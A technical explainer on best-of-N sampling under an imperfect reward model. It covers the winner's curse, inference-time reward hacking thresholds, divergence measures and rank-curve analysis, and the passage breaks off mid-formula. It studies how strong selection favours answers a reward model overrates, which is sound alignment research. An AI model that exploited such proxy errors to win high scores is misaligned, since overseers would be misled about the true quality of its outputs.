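# How hard to select among sampled answers when the reward score has errors

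## Choosing among sampled answers with an imperfect score

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The system draws N answers to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. It needs only extra computation when answering, and quality usually improves as N grows. However, the scoring model learns from a limited number of human judgements and makes mistakes, so choosing the highest score also partly favours the answers it overrates most. The theory of how hard to select deals with the balance between finding better answers and favouring overrated ones.

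### The set-up

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) sets out the problem in a form that much of the theory shares. The base policy π_ref is the language model before any selection. Given a prompt x, it produces each possible answer y with probability π_ref(y | x), and each sample is drawn independently. The true reward r\*(x, y) measures how good an answer is by the standard the operator cares about, such as whether a proof is valid or how helpful a reply is. When choosing an answer, the system can query only the proxy reward r̂(x, y), not r\*. The proxy is usually the output of a reward model, a neural network that developers train on comparisons in which people mark the better of two answers.

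Best-of-N draws y₁, …, y_N from the base policy, computes r̂ for each and returns the one with the highest value. It doesn't change the weights of either model. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that if a larger N makes the results worse, the selection alone is the cause. Using a smaller N reverses the decline.

The reward error of an answer is r̂ minus r\*, so a positive error means the proxy reward is too high. The regret of a selection rule is the expected true reward of a comparison policy minus that of the rule. The comparison policy can be any policy we want the rule to match.

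### Five answers, scored twice

Suppose the base policy produces five answers to one prompt, and two reward models score them. All the numbers are invented.

| Answer | True reward | First proxy | Error | Second proxy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
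| E | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

A random pick from the five answers has an expected true reward of 0.52. With the first proxy, best-of-5 returns C, which has the highest true reward, and gains 0.18 over the random pick. Every score is slightly off, but the order is right, so the regret relative to a policy that always returns C is zero.

With the second proxy, best-of-5 returns A, the worst of the five. That is 0.22 below the random pick, and the regret against C is 0.40. The second proxy ranks B, C, D and E correctly, and its errors average zero, as the first proxy's do, but one large overestimate of A is enough to make the selection fail. An operator who saw only the scores would think the wrong run went better, since the winning score is 0.90 in the bad case and 0.75 in the good one.

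*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) introduced soft best-of-N, a milder rule than best-of-N. It also draws N answers but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β). A large β makes the pick almost uniform among the N answers, and the rule approaches best-of-N as β shrinks towards zero.

Top-fraction sampling ranks the base policy's answers by the proxy reward and returns a random one from the top 1/M, so M = 10 means the top tenth. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, proposed it under the name "quantilization", and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as an error-tolerant framework for software agents.

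| Rule, applied to the five answers | Expected true reward, first proxy | Expected true reward, second proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Top two answers, one at random | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Soft best-of-5, β = 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Both milder rules avoid some, but not all, of the loss when the score is wrong, and they give up some of the gain when it is right.

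### Reward hacking

In this setting, reward hacking means that true reward falls while proxy reward rises, because selection favours answers that the score overrates. This can happen even when the score is right nearly all the time. For example, a base policy might give three kinds of answer. Half are wrong and get a low score, 49% are right and get a higher score, and the remaining 1% are wrong but contain something, perhaps a confident invented citation, that earns the highest score. A right answer has a true reward of 1 and a wrong one has a true reward of 0.

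Best-of-N returns a right answer when the N samples include at least one right answer and no specimen of the 1%. The probability of that is 0.99^N − 0.50^N:

| N | 1 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

At first, extra samples mostly help by making a right answer likely to turn up, but after N = 6 they mainly make it likely that a flawed one does. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this turning point the hacking threshold in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. From N = 71, the user would do better with a single unselected answer, even though the expected proxy reward has risen with every added sample.

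### Why the winner tends to be overrated

Khalaf and colleagues trace the problem to the winner's curse, the tendency for the winning bidder in an auction to have overestimated what the item is worth. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when someone picks the option with the highest of several noisy estimates, that estimate also tends to be too high, even when each estimate is unbiased.

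In their simplest example, every option is truly worth zero, and the estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The chosen option's estimate averages 0.85 with three options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten, according to the pages of the paper reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). With thirty options, it averages about 2. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but ranking first is evidence that an option's error was positive, and the more competitors it had to beat, the larger that error probably was.

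Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that covers options of unequal worth. Call the chosen answer c and the truly best answer b. The score of c is at least that of b, because c won. The true reward of c is at most that of b, because b is best. Subtracting one from the other,

r̂(c) − r\*(c) ≥ r̂(b) − r\*(b).

The true rewards alone determine which answer is b, so the error on b averages zero. The error on the winner therefore averages zero or more.

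The size of the effect depends on how far apart the options' true values are. With three options spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, and at two standard deviations it is 0.21. Smith and Winkler (2007) gave these figures in a correction to their paper, which had originally reported values that were much too low. Errors that the options share matter less; for example, a reward model that adds 0.2 to every answer's score doesn't change the ranking.

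The winner's curse can occur even with only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a single proposed change that makes an AI system worse by an amount e, measured with normal noise of standard deviation e. If the developers accept the change only when it measures as an improvement, the paper calculates that the measurement overestimates an accepted change by an average of about 1.53e. The accepted change therefore appears, on average, to be a gain of about half of e, although it is actually a loss of e.

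The score can overstate the winner's value even when the winner is a good choice. If every option is truly worth zero, picking the top-scored one loses no true reward. If the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the top-scored option is the best 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice, though it is still overrated on average. The overestimate and the true reward can therefore both grow with N. Reward hacking requires more than the winner's curse, and an experiment was needed to show that this further condition occurs in practice.

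### The measurements of 2022 and after

Researchers had often seen models get worse when heavily optimized against a reward model, but measuring the effect properly would have required a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its output as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then selected answers by the proxies' scores. Because they could query the gold model as often as they liked, they could measure how the true reward changed as selection pressure increased.

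It rose and then fell. For best-of-N a simple formula fitted the curves:

gain in true reward = d(a − b·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers away from the base policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance it is back to nothing. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula with data up to N = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, where it held, which makes it a good deal more convincing than a curve drawn through finished data. Larger proxy models had a smaller b and so lost less to hard selection. A larger base policy gained less from selection, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

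The simplest account of a flawed score does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward then rises in a straight line with the proxy, with slope

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward. This is the winner's curse, which on its own halves the gain but never reverses it. The measured curves did turn down, so either the noise was of another kind or the errors depended on the answers. Gao and colleagues mainly suspected that strong selection picks answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They offered this as an interpretation and did not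 test it separately.

The gold model was also not a person, and the set-up leaves out any gap between what labellers mark as better and what people really want. Some later work partly addresses these limits. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the true reward is whether the answer is correct, and accuracy again rose and then fell as N grew. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

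Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and N up to 8,192. The peak true reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For their smallest proxy, √(log M) and plain log M fit the data almost equally well (explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variance), but the data rule out growth in proportion to M or to √M.

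The fall does not always occur, however. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a task with a learned reward model, using pools of 32 real answers per prompt. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. A pool of 32 cannot reveal a downturn that begins at N = 1,000, so these results are reassuring only about selection from small pools.

### How hard to select

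An exact score removes the problem. If r̂ equals r\*, best-of-N returns the best answer it has drawn, so another sample can't make the result worse. In the example with the 1% of flawed answers, an exact checker would deliver a right answer with probability 1 − 0.51^N, which is 98% at N = 6. Each further sample roughly halves the chance of failure. With an imperfect selector, according to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), failures can fall much more slowly even where sampling helps, as a power of N instead of exponentially. Formal proofs come close to the exact case, because a computer can check them. A test suite shows exactly whether a program passes its tests, but passing is only a proxy for correctness where the tests have gaps.

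For every other score, whether one can select as hard as compute permits depends on the kind of error. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) study errors that are independent of the true reward. They conclude that selection can go on without limit if extreme errors are rare enough, but that very hard selection does no better than a random draw if they are too common. Thomas and Kwa concede that independence is a strong assumption, since elaborate plans are probably both more consequential and harder to judge. The 1% example shows why this assumption matters. Its errors are bounded, and so not extreme in Thomas and Kwa's sense, but hard selection still does far worse than a random draw because the largest errors are all on wrong answers.

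## How to measure the strength of selection

Best-of-N, soft best-of-N and top-fraction sampling each have a setting that controls how hard they select: N, β or M. These settings are on different scales, so comparing the rules requires a common measure. The usual starting point is an answer's density ratio, which is how many times more likely the rule is to return that answer than the base policy is to produce it. The theory mostly uses three summaries of these ratios: the largest ratio, the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence. These can give very different impressions of how strongly the same rule selects.

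### Best-of-N in terms of ranks

Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher on the proxy reward. Suppose for now that two draws never have the same score. A single draw from the base policy is then equally likely to land at any rank, and best-of-N returns the highest of N such ranks. The highest rank is below u only if all N are, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

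N·u^(N−1).

The base policy has density 1 at every rank, so this is also the density ratio. The ratio does not depend on the scores themselves because, as Gui and colleagues note, best-of-N uses the proxy reward only to rank the answers.

With N = 16, an answer of median rank (u = 0.5) has a ratio of about 0.0005, so best-of-16 almost never returns it. The ratio is 3.3 at rank 0.9 and 13.8 at rank 0.99. The ratio passes 1 at rank 0.83, so best-of-16 makes the top 17% of answers more common and the rest rarer. With N = 64, 47% of the returned answers come from the top 1%.

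N draws give an answer N chances to appear, so selection can make it at most N times as likely. The ratio reaches this maximum at the top rank.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio over selected answers. Taking the logarithm of N·u^(N−1) gives

KL = log N + (N−1) · (average of log u over selected answers).

Under the base policy, −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The highest of N ranks has the smallest of N such values, and the smallest of N independent exponentials averages 1/N. The average of log u is therefore −1/N, and

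KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the formula using the same switch to exponential variables. For large N, the formula's value is close to log N − 1, so each doubling of N adds about 0.69 nats.

The chi-squared divergence is the base-policy average of (ratio − 1)². The ratio itself always averages 1 under the base policy, so this equals the average squared ratio minus 1. The integral of N²·u^(2N−2) from 0 to 1 is N²/(2N−1), which gives

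chi-squared = N²/(2N−1) − 1.

The coverage coefficient C of best-of-N, which appears in bounds on regret, is N²/(2N−1). For large N this is roughly N/2, so C grows in proportion to N, whereas the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

### When scores tie

Language models produce discrete text, so the same answer can come up twice, and different answers can share a score. An answer with a base probability of 0.2 takes up a band of ranks 0.2 wide, and its density ratio is the average of N·u^(N−1) over that band. This averaging can lower each of the three measures but never raise it, so the formulas above, which are exact without ties, become upper bounds when there are ties.

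*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its example is a model with two equally likely answers that score 0 and 1. Selection can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 nats at N = 1,000. Gao and colleagues had computed all their best-of-N distances from the formula, including the figure of about 10 nats for N = 60,000. Mroueh extended the upper bound to outputs that do not form a finite set, and showed that it is exact when scores vary continuously and no two answers have the same score.

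The earlier example, in which 1% of answers are flawed, also has ties if all flawed answers get one score and all other answers get another. Best-of-64 then makes flawed answers 47 times as likely, rather than 64 times. The KL divergence is 1.87 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 22, while the formulas give 3.17 nats and 31.

For long answers the discrepancy is usually tiny. If different answers have different scores and none has a base probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ. With N = 64 and δ at one in a million, that is 0.008 nats. Short factual answers are another matter. When Beirami and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well off at N of about 20. They suggest estimating the divergence from ε, the base policy's probability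 of the answer that won. A simple version is

log[(1 − (1−ε)^N) / ε],

which on average is never below the true value. It levels off at log(1/ε) once N is much larger than 1/ε, as the true divergence does. For very improbable answers it is too high by nearly 1 nat, and Beirami and colleagues give a refined version that removes this excess. They have not proved that the refined version also stays above the true value on average, but it did so in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

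The mistake in the older work was conservative, because a curve of reward against KL divergence drawn with the formula does not make best-of-N look better than it is.

### Top-fraction sampling

With top-fraction sampling, every answer in the top 1/M becomes M times as likely, and every other answer gets a ratio of zero. The maximum ratio is therefore M. Every returned answer has this ratio, so the average log ratio over returned answers is log M. The base-policy average of the squared ratio is (1/M)·M² = M, so the chi-squared divergence is M − 1.

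One way to apply the rule is to set a threshold at the score that marks off the top 1/M of answers, then draw until an answer reaches it. Beirami and colleagues analyse this procedure, which they call "rewind-and-repeat", and obtain the same KL divergence. It takes M draws on average, but a single run may take many more. If the first success comes at draw T, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T−1) estimates the divergence without requiring M in advance, because its average is exactly log M.

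| N or M | Maximum ratio, both rules | KL, best-of-N | KL, top fraction | Chi-squared, best-of-N | Chi-squared, top fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 2.77 | 7.3 | 15 |
| 64 | 64 | 3.17 | 4.16 | 31.3 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 499 | 999 |

At the same maximum ratio, top-fraction sampling moves further from the base policy than best-of-N on the other two measures, because all its answers get the full ratio, while best-of-N gives it only to the very best. At equal KL divergence, best-of-N has the higher maximum ratio. For example, best-of-64 has the same KL divergence as sampling from the top 1/24, but its maximum ratio is 64 instead of 24. As N grows, best-of-N's maximum ratio approaches e (about 2.7) times that of top-fraction sampling.

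### Equal KL, very different maximum ratios

A factor of 2.7 is small compared with what is possible. Consider a rule that returns an ordinary base-policy sample 99% of the time and an answer from the top billionth the other 1% of the time. Answers in that top billionth become about 10 million times as likely as before, and all others become 1% less likely. The KL divergence is

0.01 · log(10,000,000) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats.

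Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats and a maximum ratio of 2. The odd rule is milder as measured by KL divergence, but its maximum ratio is 5 million times as large. Its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000, compared with 1/3 for best-of-2.

The KL divergence misses the danger because it takes logarithms before averaging, so a huge ratio on rare answers adds little. The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio instead. For any rule,

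KL ≤ log(1 + chi-squared) ≤ log(maximum ratio).

For best-of-64, the three measures are 3.17, 3.47 and 4.16. For top-fraction sampling, all three equal log M. A cap on the maximum ratio therefore caps the other two measures, and it also limits how much more likely any harmful answer can become. A cap on the KL divergence does not provide that limit.

Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without any benefit, while a small, well-chosen change can alter its behaviour a lot while adding little KL. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar gain. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-N's grew with log N. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*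 (2025) describes the same difference as a general pattern. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward. Within a single method, however, KL divergence gave clean and predictable curves.

Other summaries depend only on large ratios. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use one called the E_M divergence. For a chosen threshold L, it equals the probability that a selected answer has a ratio of at least L, minus L times the base policy's probability of producing such an answer. With L = 10, the value is 0.84 for sampling from the top 1/64, 0.56 for best-of-64 and 0.01 for the odd rule. The odd rule's value is low because it rarely returns an extreme answer, but how reassuring that is depends on how bad the extreme answers could be.

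### The best policy for a given KL divergence

Instead of choosing a selection rule and then measuring it, one can put a price on KL divergence and ask which policy is best at that price. The task is to find the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π[r̂] is the expected proxy reward under π, and KL(π‖π_ref) is the divergence of π from the base policy. The solution is the base policy reweighted exponentially by score:

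π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the base-policy average of exp(r̂/β), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the solution, write out KL(π‖π_β) from its definition and rearrange. For every policy π,

E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π_β).

The first term on the right is the same for all policies. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π_β. So no policy with the same or smaller KL divergence has a higher expected proxy reward than π_β.

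Best-of-N generally falls short of this optimum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example of three answers with base probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-16 reaches an expected score of 0.53 at a KL divergence of 1.64 nats, while the reweighted policy with β = 0.2 reaches 0.60 at 1.54 nats. In this example, best-of-N comes close to the best possible trade-off only when N is around 50.

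Unlike best-of-N and top-fraction sampling, the reweighted policy uses the sizes of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward model's scores. The policy is impossible to compute directly because Z is an average over every answer the model could write. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates the policy through training, and soft best-of-N does so through sampling.

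### How close soft best-of-N comes

Soft best-of-N applies the same exponential weights to a sample of N answers instead of to all possible answers. With β fixed, it approaches π_β as N grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a bound on the remaining distance:

KL(π_β‖soft best-of-N) ≤ log(1 + V/N),

where V is the variance of exp(r̂/β) under the base policy divided by its squared mean. V is also exactly the chi-squared divergence of π_β from the base policy, because the density ratio of π_β is exp(r̂/β) divided by its mean. The number of samples therefore has to be large compared with the chi-squared divergence of the policy one is aiming for. In the three-answer example with β = 0.2, V is 9.0, so the bound is 0.45 nats for N = 16, 0.09 for N = 100 and 0.009 for N = 1,000. This 1/N rate is the best possible in general.

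If scores lie between 0 and 1, V is at most sinh²(1/(2β)), where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. This limit is 0.27 for β = 1, 37 for β = 0.2 and about 5,500 for β = 0.1. The guarantee therefore requires many more samples as selection becomes stronger, and it is not useful for best-of-N itself, where β is zero. The bound also implies that soft best-of-N is within ε nats of the target whenever β is at least 1/log(1 + 4Nε). For ε = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.30 with 64 samples and 0.17 with 1,000.

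A separate question is how far soft best-of-N moves from the base policy. For scores between 0 and 1, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that

KL(soft best-of-N‖π_ref) ≤ log[ N / (1 + (N−1)·exp(−1/β)) ].

The expression inside the logarithm also limits the maximum ratio. An answer does best when it scores 1 and its N − 1 competitors all score 0. It then wins with probability 1/(1 + (N−1)·exp(−1/β)), and it has N chances to be drawn. As β becomes large, the bound falls to zero, as it should for a nearly uniform pick. As β shrinks, the bound rises to log N, which Aminian and colleagues acknowledge is looser than the best-of-N formula by (N−1)/N. With β fixed, the bound approaches 1/β as N grows, so more samples can't push soft best-of-N past that value, whereas the bound for best-of-N keeps rising.

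The bound on the KL divergence can be very loose. Aminian and colleagues convert scores to ranks, which spreads them evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy. With β = 0.2 and unlimited samples, the KL divergence for such scores is 0.65 nats, while the bound is 5 nats.

### The square-root law

The identity behind the reweighted policy also limits what any selection rule can gain. Its last term is never positive, so for every policy π and every β above zero,

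E_π[r̂] ≤ β · KL(π‖π_ref) + β · log Z.

Suppose the scores are normally distributed under the base policy, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then β · log Z works out as μ + σ²/(2β), and the gain over the base policy's average score is at most β·KL + σ²/(2β). This is true for every β, so we can pick the value that makes the limit tightest, which is β = σ/√(2·KL). The result is

gain in expected score ≤ σ·√(2·KL).

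Best-of-N comes close to this ceiling when scores are normal:

| N | KL (nats) | Ceiling on the gain, in units of σ | Actual gain of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

The KL divergence grows only with log N, so returns from extra samples diminish quickly. Doubling the number of samples from 4 to 8 raises the ceiling by 0.42σ, from 64 to 128 by 0.26σ, and from 1,000 to 2,000 by 0.20σ.

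Mroueh shows that the law holds for any score whose tails are no fatter than those of a normal distribution, which includes every score with fixed upper and lower limits. It applies to all policies, so a better algorithm can't exceed the limit. For somewhat fatter tails, the limit on the gain includes an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. For example, if scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, best-of-64 gains 3.74 at a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, and best-of-1,000 gains 6.49 at 5.91 nats. Here the gain grows about as fast as the KL divergence rather than its square root.

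The same reasoning applies to true reward, with its standard deviation in place of σ, but selection may achieve far less than this ceiling. Gao and colleagues fitted true reward with the formula d(a − b·d), where d is √KL. The first term follows the square-root law, and the second subtracts a loss that grows with the KL divergence. The proxy scores in their experiments eventually rose roughly in proportion to √KL, although a straight line fitted them poorly over the whole range.

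The amount of data behind the proxy sets a second ceiling. Aouad and colleagues model true rewards as independent and normally distributed, and suppose that the selector knows only the results of D comparisons between pairs of answers. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

σ·√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pD)}).

D comparisons involve at most 2D answers, of which about 2pD are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second ceiling becomes the limit at 6.4 nats, which best-of-N reaches at N of about 1,600. The exact figure deserves little trust, because real reward models can judge answers that resemble those in their training data, and this model reduces all such generalization to the single number p. The model does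 fit the slow growth with the amount of data that Aouad and colleagues measured for best-of-N. They also found this slow growth with the exponentially reweighted policy, which they approximated with 8,192 answers per prompt.

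## How the value of best-of-N depends on the top-ranked answers

KL divergence and related measures describe how far selection moves the returned answers from the base policy, but not whether the move improves them. That depends on the true quality of the answers the proxy ranks highest.

### The rank curve

As before, the rank u of an answer is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher on the proxy reward. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of the answers at rank u. If the proxy sorts answers perfectly, Q rises all the way from the worst answer to the best. If the score carries no information, Q is flat. Best-of-N returns an answer of rank u with density N·u^(N−1), so its expected true reward is

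V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

This is a weighted average of Q that puts more weight on the top-ranked answers as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues used this set-up to look for the hacking threshold, and Gui and colleagues worked out how V depends on the shape of Q.

Best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so doubling every score or replacing it with its exponential changes neither Q nor V(N). Scores that are far too high do no harm if the answers that receive them are good.

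The winner's rank averages N/(N+1). The winner comes from the top 1/N of answers 65% of the time for N = 10 and about 63% for large N. It comes from the top 3/N at least 95% of the time. With N = 100, fewer than 1% of winners rank below 0.95, so the proxy's ordering of the lower 95% hardly matters.

### A proxy that fails only in the top 1%

Suppose Q(u) = u up to rank 0.99, and Q(u) = 0 above it. The proxy sorts 99% of the answers correctly, but the answers it likes best are worthless. The formula becomes

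V(N) = ∫₀^0.99 N·u^N du = N/(N+1) · 0.99^(N+1).

The factor N/(N+1) is the value best-of-N would achieve if Q(u) = u for all u. The other factor accounts for the loss caused by the flaw and is close to the probability that no sample lands in the bad 1%.

| N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(N) | 0.490 | 0.647 | 0.785 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.709 | 0.359 |
| V(N) without the flaw | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.990 |

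When N is 69 or more, a single unselected answer would be better than the one best-of-N picks. Ordinary tests of the proxy would barely reveal this, because the proxy puts 98% of random pairs in the right order if every answer at rank u has a true reward of exactly Q(u).

Khalaf and colleagues built a similar proxy from 60,000 answers to one prompt. It equalled the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy score rose. When they reversed the top 5% this way, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N for N of about 50 or more.

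### What one more sample is worth

An extra sample changes the result only if it outranks the current winner. The change in expected true reward is then the value of Q at the new rank minus its value at the old one. Gui and colleagues add up these changes to get

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N·(1−u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at rank u, including any sudden jump. The factor u^N·(1−u) is the probability that the new sample jumps over rank u. For that to happen, all N earlier samples must lie below u, which has probability u^N, and the new one must lie above it, which has probability 1 − u. For a given N the product is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the value of another sample depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling about 1/N from the top.

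In the example, Q rises steadily to 0.99 and then drops to zero. With the second sample, the rise adds 0.167 to V and the drop subtracts 0.010. With the tenth, both amounts are 0.009 and cancel exactly, so V(9) equals V(10). With the fiftieth, the rise adds 0.0004 and the drop subtracts 0.006.

The best budget is therefore near 10, even though the flaw affects only one answer in 100. The gain from reaching higher-ranked answers shrinks roughly as 1/N², while each new draw has the same 1% chance of hitting the flaw. Gui and colleagues suggest N = u/(1−u) as a rule of thumb for the budget at which a feature at rank u matters most. Here the rule gives 99, far above the best budget, so it is a poor guide to that budget when Q drops abruptly. Every N from 6 to 15 comes within 0.02 of the maximum, so the exact peak matters less.

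### V cannot turn more often than Q

Gui and colleagues prove that the value of best-of-N, V(N), has no more turning points than the rank curve Q. Best-of-N can smooth out a rise or fall in Q, but it can't create a new one, however irregular the scores are.

The proof is short when Q has a single peak, at rank u\*. Dividing the formula for the effect of one more sample by (u\*)^N doesn't change whether the sample helps, because (u\*)^N is positive. Each rise or fall in Q at rank u then has weight (u/u\*)^N·(1−u). As N grows, this weight shrinks for the rises, which are below u\*, and grows for the falls, which are above it. So once the losses outweigh the gains, they do so at every larger N.

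If Q never falls, drawing more samples never lowers the expected true reward. If Q has a single peak, an operator can raise N one step at a time and stop at the first step that brings no gain, because no larger N would do better.

V can also have fewer turns than Q. If Q rises steadily up to the median rank and then falls at the same rate, the second sample leaves V unchanged and every later one lowers it. Gui and colleagues found both kinds of failure when reward models ranked answers to Python programming problems. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by N = 32. With Starling-7B, accuracy fell from the start and lost 16.5 points.

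Khalaf and colleagues had earlier stated a stronger theorem: for any bounded true reward, V(N) either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This allows steady improvement, steady decline, reward hacking, and a decline followed by a recovery, which they call "reward grokking". The list is right when Q turns at most once, but the theorem is too broad. Suppose answers have a true reward of 1 if they rank between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. Then

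V(N) = 0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N.

The value of best-of-N rises to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 45 and rises again to 0.63 at N = 1,000. An operator who stopped increasing N when the value first fell would never see the recovery. The proof wrongly applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with N.

The formula for V(N) also holds for an average over many prompts, with Q as the average of their rank curves. But this average can easily have several peaks, for example when Q peaks at one rank on easy prompts and at another on hard ones. Stopping at the first loss may then miss the best budget, so Gui and colleagues recommend looking at each group of prompts separately in such cases.

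### Flaws too rare to see

Suppose two rank curves agree everywhere except in the top δ of answers. Best-of-N gives different results for them only if the winner lands in that top δ, which has probability 1 − (1−δ)^N. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, the two values of V(N) therefore differ by at most

1 − (1−δ)^N ≤ N·δ.

Gui and colleagues call this the lemma on "invisible tails". For δ = 0.001, the difference is at most 0.01 at N = 10 and 0.095 at N = 100, but it can reach 0.63 at N = 1,000. The two curves are hard to tell apart until N approaches 1/δ.

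This bound is small when N is small. For example, a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 can lower the average true reward of best-of-16 by at most 0.0016. But the bound grows in proportion to the range of true reward, so it guarantees little if a rare answer could be catastrophically bad.

The same lemma implies that testing alone can't guarantee how selection performs at large budgets. An operator might measure V(N) up to N = 256 and see it rise throughout. A flaw in the top one in 25,600 answers would have changed those values by at most 0.01, which is easy to miss, but at N = 100,000 the winner would come from the flawed group 98% of the time. Gui and colleagues show that for any pool size and any margin of error, there is a curve that matches the measured one within that margin up to that pool size, but under which selection eventually does no better than a random pick. Ruling this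 out requires knowing something about the errors, because their tails and their dependence on answer quality determine whether Q falls at the top.

### Right-or-wrong answers

When every answer is either right or wrong, the proxy reward acts as a verifier, and the ROC curve is a standard statistical way to describe how good a verifier is. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this curve to calculate the exact accuracy of best-of-N.

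Let p be the probability that the base policy answers a prompt correctly. Suppose we accept every answer whose reward score is at least some threshold. The true positive rate T is the share of correct answers we accept, and the false positive rate F is the share of wrong answers we accept. Lowering the threshold raises both, from 0 when we accept nothing to 1 when we accept everything. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots T against F as the threshold changes.

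Q(u) is now the share of answers at rank u that are right. By Bayes' rule, its odds are

Q/(1−Q) = T′ · p/(1−p),

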